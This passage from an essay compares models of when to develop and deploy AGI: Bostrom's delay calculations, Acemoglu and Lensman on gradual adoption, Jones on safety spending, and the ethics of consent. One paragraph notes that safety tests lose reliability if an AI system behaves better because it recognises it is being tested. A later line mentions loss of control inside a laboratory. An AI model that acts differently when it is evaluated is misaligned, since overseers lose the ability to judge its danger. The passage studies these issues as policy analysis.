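| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 25 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 6.4 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to 11 years. The last column overstates the longest delays, because people now alive would age during the wait and die at a rising rate. Even so, Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be short depends a good deal on his assumption of a constant death rate.

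How long to wait also depends on other assumptions. If people value the near future more than the distant future, centuries of extra life count for less and they should wait longer. If life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. A medical breakthrough without AGI would also justify a longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI.

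In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time until AGI is technically possible from a pause between then and full deployment. Once researchers have the actual system to study, he expects safety research to speed up sharply for a few weeks or months and to remain fast for about a year. The best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

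Tests could help decide when the pause should end. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time. It would pass three in a row about half the time, compared with 73% of the time for a system with a 10% risk, so three passes hardly distinguish the two. A system with an 80% risk would pass all three less than 1% of the time, so tests like these would mainly catch very dangerous systems. They would also be less reliable if a system behaved better because it recognised the test.

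This plan is a reason not to limit investment in AI capabilities now, but it depends on two conditions. Researchers must be able to study a nearly finished AGI safely, and its developer must be able to stop before deploying it, which Bostrom admits is harder when competition is close. If the developer couldn't stop, hurrying would have brought the danger sooner without the safety gains meant to justify it. Limiting investment gives up some of those gains but doesn't depend on anyone stopping at the last moment.

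### The critics of Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow standpoint as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth examining separately.

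The reply is fair as a defence of the method. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But its practical slogan is easier to remember than these qualifications. Someone who uses the slogan to oppose a limit on investment also has to defend the choice to leave out future generations.

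### How fast to put a new technology to use

Governments can slow the use of AI as well as its development. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that could raise output throughout the economy but may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous. In their main example, that chance starts at 20%, and if the technology is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance to about 8%.

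Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least harm. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the economy grows 2.6% a year under the new technology and 2% under the old. Raising growth under the new technology to 3.8% extends this to almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when the future will be very rich. This holds only where a disaster would cost more than the technology produces. Where the potential harm is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

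In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax that differed between industries could correct this. Where such a tax is impractical, a government could ban the technology's most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen far enough. Neither measure limits spending on research.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the harms at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024) examines the case where people learn by using it, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. This is a strong argument for trying chatbots in schools early, but a weak one for adopting a system that might prevent people from reversing anything. Limits on adoption also do little about loss of control inside a laboratory, where the break-in at Hugging Face began.

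### Money, time or both

These models favour different measures mainly because they assume risks of different sizes. Jones's 1% risk justifies enormous spending on safety but hardly any delay. A one-year delay would have to remove three quarters of the risk to be worthwhile for people now alive, while even ten years of spending 15.8% of GDP removes only a third of it. If the risk is 20%, a delay that lowers it by one percentage point is worthwhile, and so is a large increase in safety research.

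Safety funding and extra time can also make each other more useful. Suppose a year of safety research at today's funding would lower a 20% risk by 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to justify a delay. If better funding raised that to one point, the delay would be worthwhile. In that case the increase in funding should come first, because a pause in which few people work on safety has most of the drawbacks of a well-funded one and few of the benefits. If more money can't speed up work on some safety problems, the case for limiting capabilities becomes stronger.

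Each year of a limit on investment delays AGI by less than a year, but this doesn't change how much safety each year of delay must add to break even. A freeze that delays AGI by six months leads to about half as many deaths as a full year's delay, so it has to add about half as much safety. But if the limit also cut the computing available for safety research, the time gained would be less useful.

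Gilson (2026), writing about Jones's work for Stanford's business school, says that planning for these risks requires diverting money from the AI race to safety research. Jones's calculation supports the safety spending but does little to show where the money should come from, because he takes AI's development as given. He leaves open whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax would fund some safety research and take some money from the AI race, although a moderate one would slow progress by only about a month.

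### Invented probabilities

In Jones's growth model, people run the AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1% but switch it off immediately if it is 2%, and he calls both numbers "completely made up". He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. There is even less evidence about how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk, which matters at least as much in deciding whether to wait.

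The models are still useful for working out what someone must believe to hold a position consistently. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. If he means, say, that two years would cut it from 10% to 5%, the gain is about 2.5 percentage points a year, several times the reduction needed to justify a delay. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is the default outcome, which makes that threshold very low, but on their view a delay helps only if it lasts long enough for someone to solve the problem. Someone who rejects every estimate of the risk also has no basis for claiming that moving fast is safe.

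### Whose lives count, and who may decide

How long a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose interests count, as Bostrom's own work shows. In 2003 he argued that if all possible future generations matter, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. His 2026 paper favours much shorter delays because it considers only people who already exist. Most people probably hold a view between these. They care more about people alive today than about people a million years from now, but they would also regard the end of humanity as worse than eight billion separate deaths.

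People alive today have conflicting interests too. A 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. If AGI carries a 20% risk of death, a one-year delay benefits them if it cuts that risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying in the next year needs a cut of 4.2 points. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But many of them would accept worse chances for themselves to protect their grandchildren.

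Developing AGI differs from surgery because a patient chooses to risk only his own life, whereas a few companies could expose everyone to the risk of AGI without their consent. Those companies would also receive an unusually large share of the profits if it went well. Binder found that selfish actors should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so safer methods may not always make the world safer. If a new technique cut the risk from 30% to 10%, a developer who would have waited at 30% might go ahead at 10%.

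Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone dying of cancer may want AGI developed sooner despite the risk, and a government that forbids this takes away a possible cure. Many moral views treat imposing a new danger as worse than failing to rescue someone, which favours waiting. But a ban also stops other people from attempting the rescue.

Unanimous consent is impossible whether AGI is launched or delayed. Societies face a smaller version of this problem when they require trials of new medicines, knowing that some patients will die before an effective drug is approved. People accept such rules partly because a public authority makes them, has to give reasons for them and can change them. A company that launches AGI on its own judgement does not meet that standard, and neither does an international body that can extend a ban indefinitely without answering to voters.
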